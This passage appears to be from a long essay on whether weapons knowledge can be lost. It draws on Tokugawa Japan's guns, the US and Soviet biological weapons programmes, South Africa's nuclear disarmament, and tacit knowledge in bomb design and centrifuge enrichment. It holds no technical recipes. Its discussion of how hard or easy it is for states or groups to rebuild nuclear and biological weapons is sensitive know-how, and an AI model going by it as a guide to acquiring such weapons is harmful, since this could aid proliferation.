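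Villagers kept a lot of guns. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they had more than 1,000, while the warriors had only 200. Perrin's turning point of 1637 fits the evidence especially badly. A great peasant uprising began in the south-west that year, and after crushing it, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. The government then dismissed him, and in 1639 his replacement gave the guns back.

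The Japanese kept guns but mostly stopped shooting at one another. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns in a quarrel over land or water. Lords generally refrained from firing on protesters, and protesters who brought guns fired them as signals. Villages also decided who could have a gun. In one record, a man lost the use of his because his neighbours judged him selfish. Enomoto attributes this restraint to unification, harsh punishment and an informal understanding between lords and villagers. Contempt for guns, which Perrin's followers stress, had little to do with it.

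Perrin has a better case about technical progress. Alexander Astroth, whom the blogger lupusyonderboy (2021) quotes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, argues that the Tokugawa government deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns in the seventeenth century. Other historians think that peace removed the reason to improve them. Manufacture cannot have stopped completely, because the mountain villages of Shiiba had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Around 1820, a gunsmith named Kunitomo Ikkansai also built air guns after studying a Dutch one. But most Japanese guns were still matchlocks long after European armies had replaced theirs.

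The Japanese rearmed quickly once they felt threatened. The lord of Saga, whose domain helped guard Nagasaki, built a furnace for casting iron cannon in 1850, three years before an American squadron under Matthew Perry sailed into the bay at Edo, now Tokyo. His men worked from a Dutch book and had no foreign teacher. Their first castings failed, but they soon made usable guns, and after Perry's visit the government ordered fifty from them to defend the bay. They could draw on experienced metal casters and on potters who could make heat-resistant bricks, so the book supplied only part of the skill they needed. In the 1860s Japanese buyers imported hundreds of thousands of rifles, and in 1880 the army adopted one that a Japanese officer had designed.

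Japan had therefore kept its guns and the knowledge of how to make them, but had lost interest in better ones, which it got from abroad within about thirty years. For two centuries, the sea protected the country from foreign armies while the government kept its own lords from fighting. The sea stopped being enough protection in the 1850s, when powers with stronger navies forced the government to accept unfavourable treaties.

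Japan came closest to giving up the gun in 1945, under American-led occupation. The occupiers sent troops to search houses, and the police spread rumours that the troops had special detectors. By March 1946, the authorities had confiscated about 396,000 rifles and 384,000 hunting rifles. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to this campaign.

### The American biological weapons programme

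President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the offensive programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but continued research on defence.

Nixon's advisers thought that the country did not need these weapons because it had nuclear ones. Some also worried that American work was showing poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By that reasoning, giving up the weapons could make Americans safer even if it erased no knowledge, because it reduced what others could learn from American work. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that officials at the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of toxins despite Nixon's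 order.

After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, much of the expertise stayed in the same place. *Germs*, by the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, describes Bill Patrick, who had worked on the weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland for two decades and risen to head its product development. He stayed there after 1969 and did defensive work. The Federal Bureau of Investigation still relied on his weapons expertise in late 1985, when it flew him out to examine the compound of a cult that had poisoned restaurant food in Oregon.

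The American case is one of lost will, at least for the first few decades, since a scientist who was 30 in 1969 could have worked until about 2004. Defensive research would have kept some skills in use after that, but it offered little practice in producing weapons on a large scale, so production skills probably faded first. Nothing prevented a rival from exploiting the American decision, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its own programme. The United States relied on its nuclear arsenal to deter an attack.

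### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa went further than the United States and tried to destroy the knowledge as well as the weapons. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) lists one demonstration device, five usable weapons and one unfinished weapon in 1989. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, had inspected the programme's remains for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President F. W. de Klerk halted the programme soon after taking office in September 1989 and on 26 February 1990 ordered the weapons' destruction. In March 1993 he told parliament that the weapons had existed.

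South Africa's nuclear weapons were easy to give up because few people wanted them. Kelley found that the armed forces had shown little interest. A safety defect had left the country without a usable weapon between 1982 and 1988, and the bombs were unsuited to the war in Angola and Namibia, which was over for South Africa by 1990. None of its neighbours had nuclear weapons, so no rival could take advantage of its disarmament.

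According to South African History Online, officials also destroyed about 12,000 documents, which was later explained as an attempt to prevent the next government from rebuilding the bomb. The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that officials had shredded most of the classified papers and wrecked the sensitive components by the time de Klerk spoke in 1993. The archivist Verne Harris describes this as part of a much wider destruction of state papers in the last years of apartheid, so preventing proliferation may not have been the only motive. In *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, he also reports evidence that some nuclear records survived.

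Destroying records makes disarmament harder to prove. In *在南非的核查* ("Verification in South Africa", 1995), the inspectors von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos describe checking declared nuclear material against old operating and accounting records, including those from closed plants. If South Africa had destroyed these records too, the inspectors would have had much more trouble establishing that no uranium was missing.

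The IAEA later lost its records of the 1993 visits. It had kept them locked away and shared the detailed findings with no member state, so there was no second copy. By 2004 staff could find almost none of them. Some files turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the next year. Kelley then had to reconstruct much of the history from memory. The agency's secrecy had contributed to the loss of knowledge that it would need if another country disarmed.

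The people who had built South Africa's bombs remained after the country gave them up. *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (Buys, 2007) estimates that about 400 people worked directly on the bombs over the life of the programme. In March 1994 sixteen former employees threatened to sell secrets to the highest bidder unless they got better redundancy terms. Armscor, the state arms company, obtained a court order to silence them. *South Africa* (1994), a US Defense Intelligence Agency summary from that April, adds that they reportedly offered to build bombs for anyone who would guarantee their salaries.

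Buys surveyed former staff and found that 71 per cent of those made redundant were "very dissatisfied", compared with 8 per cent of those transferred to other jobs. Finding staff new work therefore seems a sensible way to reduce the risk that they will sell what they know. But technical jobs also keep some of their old skills in practice. A government that wants its experts to be loyal and out of practice may have to pay them to do unrelated work.

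Expertise in enriching uranium was harder to contain than the bomb programme itself. Kelley reports that in 1993 a former weapons plant was still making parts of a kind used in enrichment, and suspects that this work helped the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. A chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2011) records that diplomats named South Africa as one of the countries where Libya's nuclear suppliers had been based.

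South Africa also kept hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the hardest part of such a weapon to obtain, and still had some in 2015. In Ritchie's terms, the country was closer to weak decline than the shredded documents suggest. It no longer wanted a bomb and had destroyed most of the documents, but it kept the uranium, and the people who had worked on the bomb would take decades to retire. An engineer who was 25 in 1989 turns 65 in 2029. South Africa's case doesn't affect whether humanity could uninvent nuclear weapons, since other countries went on making them.

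### The peacock flower

Europeans learned in the Caribbean about plants used to end pregnancies, and even published this knowledge, but never took it up. In 1705 the German-born naturalist Maria Sibylla Merian published a book on the insects of Surinam, then a Dutch colony. Enslaved Amerindian and African women had told her that they used the seeds of a plant she called the peacock flower to end pregnancies, so that their children would not be born into slavery, and she reported this in the book. The historian Londa Schiebinger, who made the case famous, writes in *Exotic abortifacients and lost knowledge* (2008) that European travellers identified eight plants that people in the region used in this way.

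Ships regularly brought seeds and live plants of the peacock flower to Europe, where gardeners liked its red and yellow blossoms. But knowledge of its use did not take hold there. Caspar Commelin, a professor of botany in Amsterdam, prepared notes for Merian's book and must have known what it contained. Yet in 1727 Hermann Boerhaave of Leiden, a leading authority on medicinal plants, wrote that the peacock flower had "no known virtues".

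Schiebinger attributes this to what the people in charge wanted rather than to the law, since Europe had no consistent rules against abortion until later. Governments believed that a large population made a country rich and strong, and plantation owners wanted enslaved women to have more children. Neither they nor the trading companies saw any profit in such drugs. Few of the Europeans collecting plants were women, and in Europe male surgeons were taking over wealthier patients from midwives, who had used herbs.

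This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it explains why something did not happen. Besides Merian, Hans Sloane and Alexander von Humboldt also described abortifacients, as *Female naturalists and the patterns of suppression of women scientists in history* notes. *Black Healers, Surgeons and ‘Witches’* quotes Samuel Fahlberg, a government doctor on the Swedish island of St Barthélemy, who published a note on another local plant reputed to cause abortion. Europeans who wanted the information could have found it in several books. Most of the time nobody needed to suppress it, because the people who could have developed it were not interested.

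Women in the Caribbean kept their knowledge of herbal abortifacients. Schiebinger told Alistair Sponsel in *Selective Memory* (2011) that she met people there in the 2000s who still used them, and that one always has to ask who has forgotten something. European medicine never had this knowledge of the peacock flower and lacked the will to learn it.

Europe's own herbal tradition came closer to being lost. Midwives had long used savin, a kind of juniper, to induce abortions, and had passed on what they knew mostly by word of mouth. As they lost status and governments cracked down, much of that knowledge disappeared. Prussian officials even felled the savin trees in Berlin's Tiergarten. Doctors left abortifacients out of the new drug trials of the eighteenth century and came to regard them as dangerous. Schiebinger thinks the drugs probably did become more dangerous, because the women who had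 known how to use them were no longer there to advise.

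## Hands-on knowledge in nuclear weapons design

Books went on naming savin after the midwives who could use it safely had gone. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could go the same way. They accepted that the physics is in too many libraries to disappear, but they thought that physics alone had never been enough to make a bomb. Their argument, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, has four steps:

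- Designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement that no document or computer program contains.
- Designers acquire this judgement by working for years beside experienced colleagues, and nuclear tests show them where it is wrong.
- If design and testing stop for long enough (they suggest two generations), the people who have the judgement die without successors.
- Anyone who wanted the weapons after that would have to invent them again. Old drawings would help, but nobody could simply copy from them.

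"Uninvention" is a stronger word than this conclusion needs. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not think reinvention would be impossible, and they called the weapons uninvented only in a "qualified" sense. They mainly claim that recreating a lost skill may take as long as acquiring it did originally, whereas copying a book is much quicker than writing one. If they are right, a state that broke a disarmament agreement decades after signing it would need years to rearm, and other states might catch it in the meantime.

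### What the designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. By then designers relied on "codes", computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that simulate a nuclear explosion. Of all groups, they should have been the most likely to have made their know-how explicit.

The designers said it had not. The codes left out some of the physics, and one interviewee thought they explained at most 95 per cent of what happens, and sometimes only half. Staff therefore adjusted the codes to match past tests and used a new one only after it had reproduced earlier results. Even so, they thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the explosion's yield (the energy released). Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Somebody then had to decide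 how far to trust it for a weapon that differed from those already tested, and the designers called this judgement. One of them tried to write it all down in a classified textbook, but gave up.

A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and no more than eighty at the peak in the 1970s. Designers reviewed one another's work severely. One told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test, and that he had seen men in tears over how colleagues received their proposals. Judgement about designs therefore belonged partly to the group, and Collins considers that kind of tacit knowledge the hardest to make explicit.

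Manufacturing required judgement too. The thousands of parts in a weapon inevitably picked up small scratches, and only a designer could say whether a particular scratch mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, was ruling on 150 to 200 reports of such flaws a month for each type of weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an insider's admission that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and the trouble with Fogbank later confirmed this.

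Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in saying that design relies on judgement that depends on testing, which a ban would damage. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem themselves, and reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

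That is a reasonable answer to the charge of bias, but the interviews still provide little evidence about how much judgement a basic bomb requires. Nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, finely tuned weapons, which designers describe as "near the cliff" because a small change can make them fail. Larger and simpler weapons are less sensitive to small changes.

### Copying a bomb that already worked

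The first bomb was simple by later standards, but the physicists who planned it badly underestimated the work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once somebody had produced the material for it. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because it had taken on the job of purifying plutonium, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

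Scientists in later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some had much more help than that. If explicit knowledge were enough to build one, they should have been quicker than the first programme. The table uses the approximate dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected.

| Country | Start | First explosion or weapon | Years | Known help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
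| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A stolen description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had been at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some papers left by Soviet advisers |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 (no test) | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and set aside a design of their own because copying seemed safer. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people to staff the design centre, and officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. According to Khariton, his scientists still had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

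Britain had experienced people as well as information, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, in many of its divisions. They had to leave their papers behind, so they helped to write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the original work. In 1944 planners had expected fewer than 400 staff to be enough for all of Britain's atomic research, but by 1952 the research employed more than 5,000, including over 1,000 on the weapon. The team also failed to make an exact copy of the American bomb. They thought it too dangerous for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled bomb, and the changes this required led to a different design.

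Pakistan reportedly received the complete design of a bomb that China had already tested, and still took several years to master it. An American official remarked that having a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but he thinks the gift did little to speed Pakistan up.

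These histories fit the thesis, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Every country in the table also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which usually took far more money and labour than the design. The Soviet Union did this while recovering from a devastating war, and some later governments were in less of a hurry. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can work out from such dates how long the design alone would have taken. The stolen description also helped. If Holloway is right that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two, they cut the time it would otherwise have needed by between a fifth and a third.

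Livermore's early years come closer to a fair test. When the laboratory opened in September 1952, its staff could read the Los Alamos documents and draw on the American stock of bomb material. Their first two tests, in 1953, were fizzles, and one left the device's tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield, and Livermore had no success until March 1955.

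But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1995, every foreign country that had tested a bomb had succeeded at the first attempt. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, was disappointing, yielding less than a kiloton.) So cautious newcomers without access to American laboratories did better than ambitious newcomers inside them. Inexperience seems to have hurt designers most when they tried something new.

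Dennis draws a more modest conclusion than MacKenzie and Spinardi. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but will probably make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. This fits the record well, since all seven countries in the table eventually got the bomb.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far physicists could get without any experience of weapons. The name referred to the official worry about which country would be next to get the bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group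 that published newly declassified papers on the project, managers isolated the three from the rest of the laboratory and let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

Dobson and Selden completed the design by April 1967. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was more interesting. They were confident that their weapon would work without a test. After their last briefing, the weapons designer James Frank told them that their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

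Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle to a country building the bomb was getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that releases the energy, rather than scientific know-how. If so, the thesis fails for simple weapons, since the three students had learned nothing from any weapons designer.

The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the design was a success. The government has blacked out most of the laboratory's evaluation, but in the remaining sentences the reviewers report that their own detailed calculations disagreed with the newcomers' figures, and they call confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. The only evidence of success Wellerstein found was Frank's remark, which Dobson recalled decades later.

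The papers released in 2025 add a little evidence that the experiment succeeded. Frank told official audiences at the time that it had, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. But his reasons are still secret, so outsiders cannot check them.

The design may have been sound, but nobody built it. Wellerstein points out that producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling them without being killed would have been a much larger task. Newcomers would have had to learn most of the practical skills at that stage. The three also had help that a real country would lack. According to Nautilus, they described each test they wanted to run in writing, and experienced bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back. They therefore got expert results without gaining practice at testing, which MacKenzie and Spinardi say is one of the main things a newcomer has to acquire.

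When an audience member asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He also told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

The experiment does count against the idea that a designer has to learn from another designer. Dobson thought their great advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. A pause in design would not take that knowledge away. Each successful programme also showed the next country how hard the job was. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, many people in France thought only a superpower could make a bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952.

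### Was the real barrier the material?

The Manhattan Project had up to 45,000 people building its plutonium reactors, about fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. The planners of the Nth Country Experiment also expected plutonium to be their imaginary country's main expense. They estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff to run. If plutonium is the main barrier to building a bomb, forgetting how to design one would make less difference than forgetting how to produce plutonium.

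Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this barrier has largely gone as well. He studied the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by raising the proportion of the isotope that weapons require, and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic one without foreign help or access to controlled goods. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his team had examined 21 centrifuge programmes and spoken to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. More than a dozen countries had developed the machine independently. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes him on how much the work had shrunk. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee had some 12,000 employees at its peak, but by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant for a small weapons programme.

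These small teams had to work out the practical skills for themselves, and they did it quickly. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kemp's estimate that countries developing their own simple centrifuge took two years on average. Pakistan took six years, even though it began with plans that A. Q. Khan had stolen from the European company Urenco. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the designers' choices. They were also for a more complicated machine, which Urenco had abandoned, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

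Pakistan's experience is what MacKenzie and Spinardi would predict for people who have the drawings without the know-how. But they also treat reinvention as the slow way to get a weapon, and the countries that invented their own centrifuges were three times as fast as Pakistan, which copied a design. Engineers who start afresh can choose something simple that suits the skills and factories they already have, and can use tools that the first inventors lacked. Kemp told MIT News that centrifuges had once demanded the best engineering of the day, but that ordinary industry surpassed those demands in the 1970s and 1980s. A country could therefore lose all its centrifuge experts and still find most of the necessary skill in its other industries.

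MacKenzie and Spinardi anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that civilian nuclear power and work on conventional explosives both teach skills that a bomb programme could use, and that much of the equipment early programmes had to invent is now for sale. But they doubt that buying it is enough, and cite Iraq as an example. From the mid-1970s the Iraqi government spent heavily, collected the published literature thoroughly and bought much specialised equipment from Western companies, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 was one reason, but inspectors also found a lack of skilled people.

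Kemp explains such failures differently. He told MIT News that the hard part now is knowing how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own politics and bureaucracy. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a badly run programme also struggles to train and keep skilled staff. Either way, buying equipment did not make up for a weak organisation. But the loss of old skills would do little to stop a competent state.

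Only nine countries have the bomb although many could make one, and neither skill nor material explains the difference. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Kemp attributes this restraint mainly to politics, since most governments value good relations with the United States and other countries more than having a bomb. He wants policy to focus on why states seek nuclear weapons.

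### Crude weapons and reliable ones

The thesis is weakest for a single crude device. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen fissile material could make one using ordinary equipment. He later put his name to a more cautious study, which found that the group would need specialists in several fields and people with practical experience of the work. Teller dismissed the idea of a bomb built secretly in a garage. Nobody is known to have tried, so the dispute remains open. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, also from 1995, that people prepared to take short cuts might succeed reasonably quickly, and write that South Africa did so to some extent.

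A government usually wants more than one crude device. A terrorist might be satisfied with a small or unpredictable explosion, but a government that means to deter an enemy wants to know what its weapons will do. Wellerstein thinks that gaining this confidence has been the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon since 1945. American and Soviet designers gained it through a long series of test explosions. Hands-on judgement matters more for designing reliable weapons than for making a crude device, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence for its importance is also much stronger for reliable weapons.

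The evidence is mixed on whether the hydrogen bomb depends even more on inherited judgement than the atomic bomb does. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic explosion to its first hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step than for the first bomb. However, all five countries could carry out tests along the way. Dobson and Selden could not, and although they trusted their atomic bomb without a test, they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Advanced weapons may therefore depend more on testing than on experienced teachers.

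### What happened when testing stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi also warned of an "accidental uninvention", in which the nuclear powers keep their weapons but stop testing, and gradually lose the judgement needed to look after them. There was a small precedent in the United States, which suspended tests in 1958 for about three years. Some senior staff left during the pause, and those who remained began to trust their computer programs too much. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effect of ageing on certain weapons. In 1993, 22 leading current and former Los Alamos staff met to discuss the laboratory's future, and one of them feared that plenty of people would be willing to approve untested weapons.

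By then the longer pause had begun. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and a designer who was 35 that year turned 65 in 2022, so most of the people who learned by testing have now reached retirement age. It is hard to tell how much knowledge they have taken with them, because the surest way to find out whether the remaining designers' judgement has decayed without testing would be a nuclear test.

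In *Repairing Credibility* (2012), Benjamin Sims (a sociologist at Los Alamos) and Christopher Henke revise this picture of steady decay. They describe the laboratories' response to the end of testing as a kind of repair. Staff could no longer point to a recent explosion as proof that a weapon worked, so they turned to computer simulation and to experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and changed what they accepted as good grounds for trusting a weapon. If Sims and Henke are right, an organisation that loses one way of correcting its judgement can develop another. But this took large budgets and a permanent staff, which a country that had given up its weapons would be unlikely to keep. The laboratories' adaptation is therefore weak evidence about what knowledge would survive disarmament.

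### Relearning after disarmament

Some supporters of disarmament would like countries to give up their weapons but keep the ability to make them again, so that each deters the others from cheating. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* calls this "virtual deterrence" and quotes a warning from the former American diplomat Christopher Ford. Ford accepts, as the writer Jonathan Schell had argued, that the knowledge may never leave the world. But he thinks a former nuclear power could find its designers' knowledge "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

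If Ford is right, virtual deterrence would weaken as designers retired, and it might weaken faster in some countries than in others. A government that had quietly kept a design team together could rearm years before a rival that had let its experts go. Slow relearning makes disarmament harder to reverse, but also gives each side reason to worry about how much expertise the other has kept.

MacKenzie and Spinardi are more hopeful about the delay. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can steady an unstable situation. They suggest that, with open borders and good intelligence, other countries might discover an attempt to rearm before it was complete. Kemp's finding that secret centrifuge programmes are very hard to detect makes this less certain. If a state could also produce its fissile material within a few years, the delay in design work alone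 might not give inspectors enough time.

For that reason, the thesis makes more sense as part of a larger plan than on its own as a way to get rid of the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree, and along with the loss of skill they want stricter control of fissile material and governments that see their interests differently. Ritchie develops this into an account of disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system, in which tacit knowledge erodes while materials, institutions and meanings also change. Governments would need new arrangements to manage the closure.

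The order of these steps would matter, because a disarming state needs people who understand its weapons to take them apart safely, and inspectors need some of the same knowledge to recognise a restarted programme. Some of the expertise would therefore have to outlast the weapons, and governments would have to decide who should keep it and for how long.

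## Hands-on knowledge in biological weapons programmes

Biological weapons have no bottleneck like the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs, because disease-causing organisms exist in nature and civilian laboratories use much of the equipment a weapons programme needs. If a lack of hands-on knowledge did not hold these programmes back, it is hard to see what else would, apart from the law and people's reluctance to use such weapons.

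Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University in Virginia, thinks a lack of hands-on knowledge greatly hinders people trying to make biological weapons. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former Soviet and American programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls asking a Russian veteran whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon. He thought it would be easy until she asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. His change of mind suggests that experts forget how much they know, although people asked to look for difficulties will usually find some.

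### The plant at Stepnogorsk

The main case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent detailed written instructions, with samples, to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. According to the paper, the plant's staff could not make the weapon from these, and filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to the plant's equipment, its workers' skills and local conditions. The whole job took five years, and the result differed from the original, as did the British copy of the American atomic bomb.

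If three of the five years came after the visit, the designers' unwritten know-how explains at most about two years of the delay. The staff spent the remaining time learning things that nobody at either site had known. Better instructions could not have saved them this work, because the designers had never made the weapon in Kazakhstan.

Five years is also the most that missing knowledge could have delayed the plant. Soviet factories suffered from shortages and power cuts, and a new plant might have started slowly whatever it was making. The dates are also imprecise. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) collects reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, along with her reply. She writes that Stepnogorsk completed the production process in the early 1980s, while one reviewer quotes the book as dating large-scale tests of the weapon to the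 late 1980s.

Other Soviet sites took about as long. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) report in *Restricted Science* that moving the anthrax and smallpox weapons to large-scale production took about five years and large teams of scientists. Vector, a Siberian institute founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists from nearby Novosibirsk. Although specialists from an older weapons facility trained them, they spent five years learning weapons work. Veterans of the American programme said they had needed about two decades to feel that they understood their agents well enough.

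Kathleen Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* also studies a former production plant in Kazakhstan, and concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon. Vogel is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, so this is only partly independent support.

### Individuals, teams and organisations

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the term "reservoirs" for the places that hold a programme's knowledge. Documents hold the explicit knowledge, and three other reservoirs hold the tacit knowledge. She thinks anyone repeating the work needs all of them.

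Individuals have the kind of personal knowledge that Polanyi described. A newcomer picks it up by working for a long time beside someone who has it, often without either of them noticing.

Teams have communal knowledge, which resembles Collins's collective knowledge on a smaller scale. It comes from people working on the same project, and no member has all of it. In a restaurant kitchen, the cook who makes the sauce may have learned to leave out salt because the cook at the grill uses too much, and neither may know why the dish tastes right. If they leave for different restaurants, each keeps his own skill, but the adjustment between them is useless to either. Interviewing them separately would probably not reveal that adjustment.

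Finally, knowledge lies in the organisation, including its accepted ways of reasoning and how it arranges work. A good arrangement puts people who have a problem in touch with people who have already solved it.

This scheme suggests that disarmament aid can preserve weapons knowledge. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research at their old institutes, so that they would not take their skills to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she at first thought this sensible, but later decided it was a mistake at institutes where most of the knowledge was communal, because the money kept whole teams together and in practice. Splitting them up would have destroyed more of what they knew. But it might also have left some of them looking for work, and South Africa's experience with its redundant bomb-makers shows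 why that is dangerous.

Nobody knows how fast this hands-on knowledge fades. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tried to measure the rate and found that it depended too much on the surroundings. She expects that a Soviet veteran who had done no weapons work for thirty years could still relearn the work faster than a beginner could learn it.

### What counts as success

Secrecy makes all of this harder. A covert programme divides its staff into groups that are not allowed to talk to one another, so a scientist who is stuck cannot find out who has the answer. Its leaders also value loyalty over skill. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. The Soviet programme, which had to be kept secret after the 1972 treaty, grew enormously in its last twenty years, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley it never produced a weapon based on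 a genetically engineered agent.

Two political scientists in the 2016 roundtable, Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, admired the book but thought it needed a clearer definition of success. Hymans pointed to a 1979 accident in which anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk. He wrote that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet by the book's account, the Soviet Union did not have a finished anthrax weapon until years later.

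Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a working weapon is one that causes mass casualties when someone delivers it. The Soviet Union and the United States achieved this, while Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did not. Sverdlovsk was an accident with a product still under development. Her definition is fair for judging a weapons programme, but it does not fully answer Hymans, because a programme can endanger a city long before it has a weapon an army would accept.

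The verdicts also depend on what each government wanted. Hymans notes that South Africa asked its scientists for assassination weapons and got them. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, complains that when the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it left the false impression that it had failed to make usable ones.

Montgomery also wondered how a programme as badly run as the Soviet one had produced anything useful. Hymans suggested that its size and disorder had helped, because scientists could escape Moscow's attention, while those in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed. She credited a few able directors and politicians, whose improvements did not spread to other institutes, and pointed out that South Africa's scientists had failed despite being free of political control. Either way, the Soviet case shows that a state can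 overcome a shortage of tacit knowledge if it is willing to waste enough money and time.

### Aum Shinrikyo

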